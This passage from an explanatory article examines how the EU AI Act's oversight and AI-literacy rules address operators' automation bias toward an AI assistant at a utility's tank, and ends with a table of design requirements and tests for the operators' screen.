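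An assistant already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A utility that buys an assistant in early 2027 might therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying. Suppliers update these products often, though, and it is unclear how large a change to the model or the screen would end the exemption.

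One duty already applies to almost every assistant, and would apply to the tank's assistant if the plant were in the EU. Article 4 of the EU AI Act used to require companies to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient "AI literacy", the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Since July, companies have only had to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. An inspector could check that a course exists, but would have little basis for objecting if operators learned nothing from it.

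### A bias with a name but no remedy

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act places the duty on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. The provider has to make awareness of the bias possible, but the bias occurs at the deployer, where workload, training and habits affect how people use the system. The provider can't control the deployer's staffing. The Act also does not treat a design that encourages over-reliance as a reason to classify a system as high-risk.

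Enforcement is their other main concern. To prove automation bias, an authority would have to show that the overseer relied on the system more than was justified, and for many decisions nobody can establish what the right answer would have been. This is a serious obstacle when AI helps choose among job applicants, but less so in a plant, where a repair crew often finds the real cause and a company can simulate faults whose cause it knows. An authority that wanted evidence about the tank could ask what share of wrong suggestions operators caught in a drill.

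During drafting, lawmakers had a fuller idea of the problem than the final Act reflects. Laux and Ruschemeier quote a European Parliament opinion that cited experiments in which people relied on AI beyond its supporting role and lost chances to practise their skills. The opinion called for safe design and appropriate training to overcome the bias. The recitals of the final Act, which explain its purpose, no longer contain this passage.

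The law should arguably not prescribe a specific remedy, because experiments on cognitive forcing and on showing operators evidence for and against each possible cause had mixed results, and requiring one screen design could make a poor one compulsory. Technical standards are easier to revise than a law. As a compromise, Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards accompanying the Act refer to the current state of research and make both providers and deployers accountable.

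Official guidance is so far only partial. The European Union acknowledges in the amending regulation that the standards are late. The regulation also requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and on the deployer's duties in Article 26. These guidelines would be the natural place to explain what awareness of automation bias requires under Article 14, and by covering Articles 14 and 26 the Commission could address design and working conditions together. Meanwhile, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, found that the Act offers limited operational guidance, and worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist of questions. Their checklist is for recruitment software, but a utility could prepare one for its control room in the same way.

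CISA and ASD's ACSC advise checking AI output against other sensors, which is the closest thing plants have to a practical answer. The advice isn't part of EU law, but German and Dutch agencies helped write it, so European companies have reason to take it seriously.

### From the rules to the tank's screen

None of these texts specifies a screen design, so the table below turns them into requirements for the tank's assistant, with a test for each. It includes rules that would not legally apply to the assistant, and some details go beyond the rules. Article 14, for example, lets people reject an output but doesn't require a reason. A reason is useful because it can alert the maintenance crew to check the flow meter. But if only rejection requires one, accepting becomes quicker, which is the wrong incentive on a busy shift. The assistant could ask for a brief reason in both cases, or wait to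 ask until the pressure has recovered.

| Requirement | At the tank | Basis | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to raw data | Flow, pressure and pump readings appear beside the suggested cause, with their recent history. | Article 14 on interpreting output; CISA and ASD's ACSC on checking other sensors | Freeze the flow reading in a simulator and count the operators who notice that the pressure is steady. |
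| Rejection with a reason | The operator can reject "supply failure", enter "faulty meter" and continue without the assistant's agreement. | Article 14 on overriding output; the reason is an addition | Plant wrong suggestions in a drill, count the rejections and check that the reasons reach maintenance. |
| Escalation | One button calls the supervisor or a field operator, and an urgent flag that nobody answers goes to a second person. | Pipeline rule on defined roles; CISA and ASD's ACSC on procedures for intervention | Leave an urgent flag unanswered and time how long it takes to reach someone who can act. |
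| Logging | The log holds the readings, the suggestion, the software version, what the operator opened and who made each change. | AI Act on record-keeping; CISA and ASD's ACSC on a separate identity for the AI | Ask someone who was not on shift to reconstruct an incident from the log. |
| Practice without the assistant | Operators regularly recover the tank in a simulator with the assistant switched off. | Pipeline rule on manual operation; CISA and ASD's ACSC on skill loss and fallback | Compare recovery times and mistakes with those from the previous drill. |
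| A limit on interruptions | Alarms, flags and questions all count towards one hourly total. | Alarm standards on rates; pipeline rule on controllers' activity | Count all messages in the busiest ten minutes of each shift, as well as the average. |
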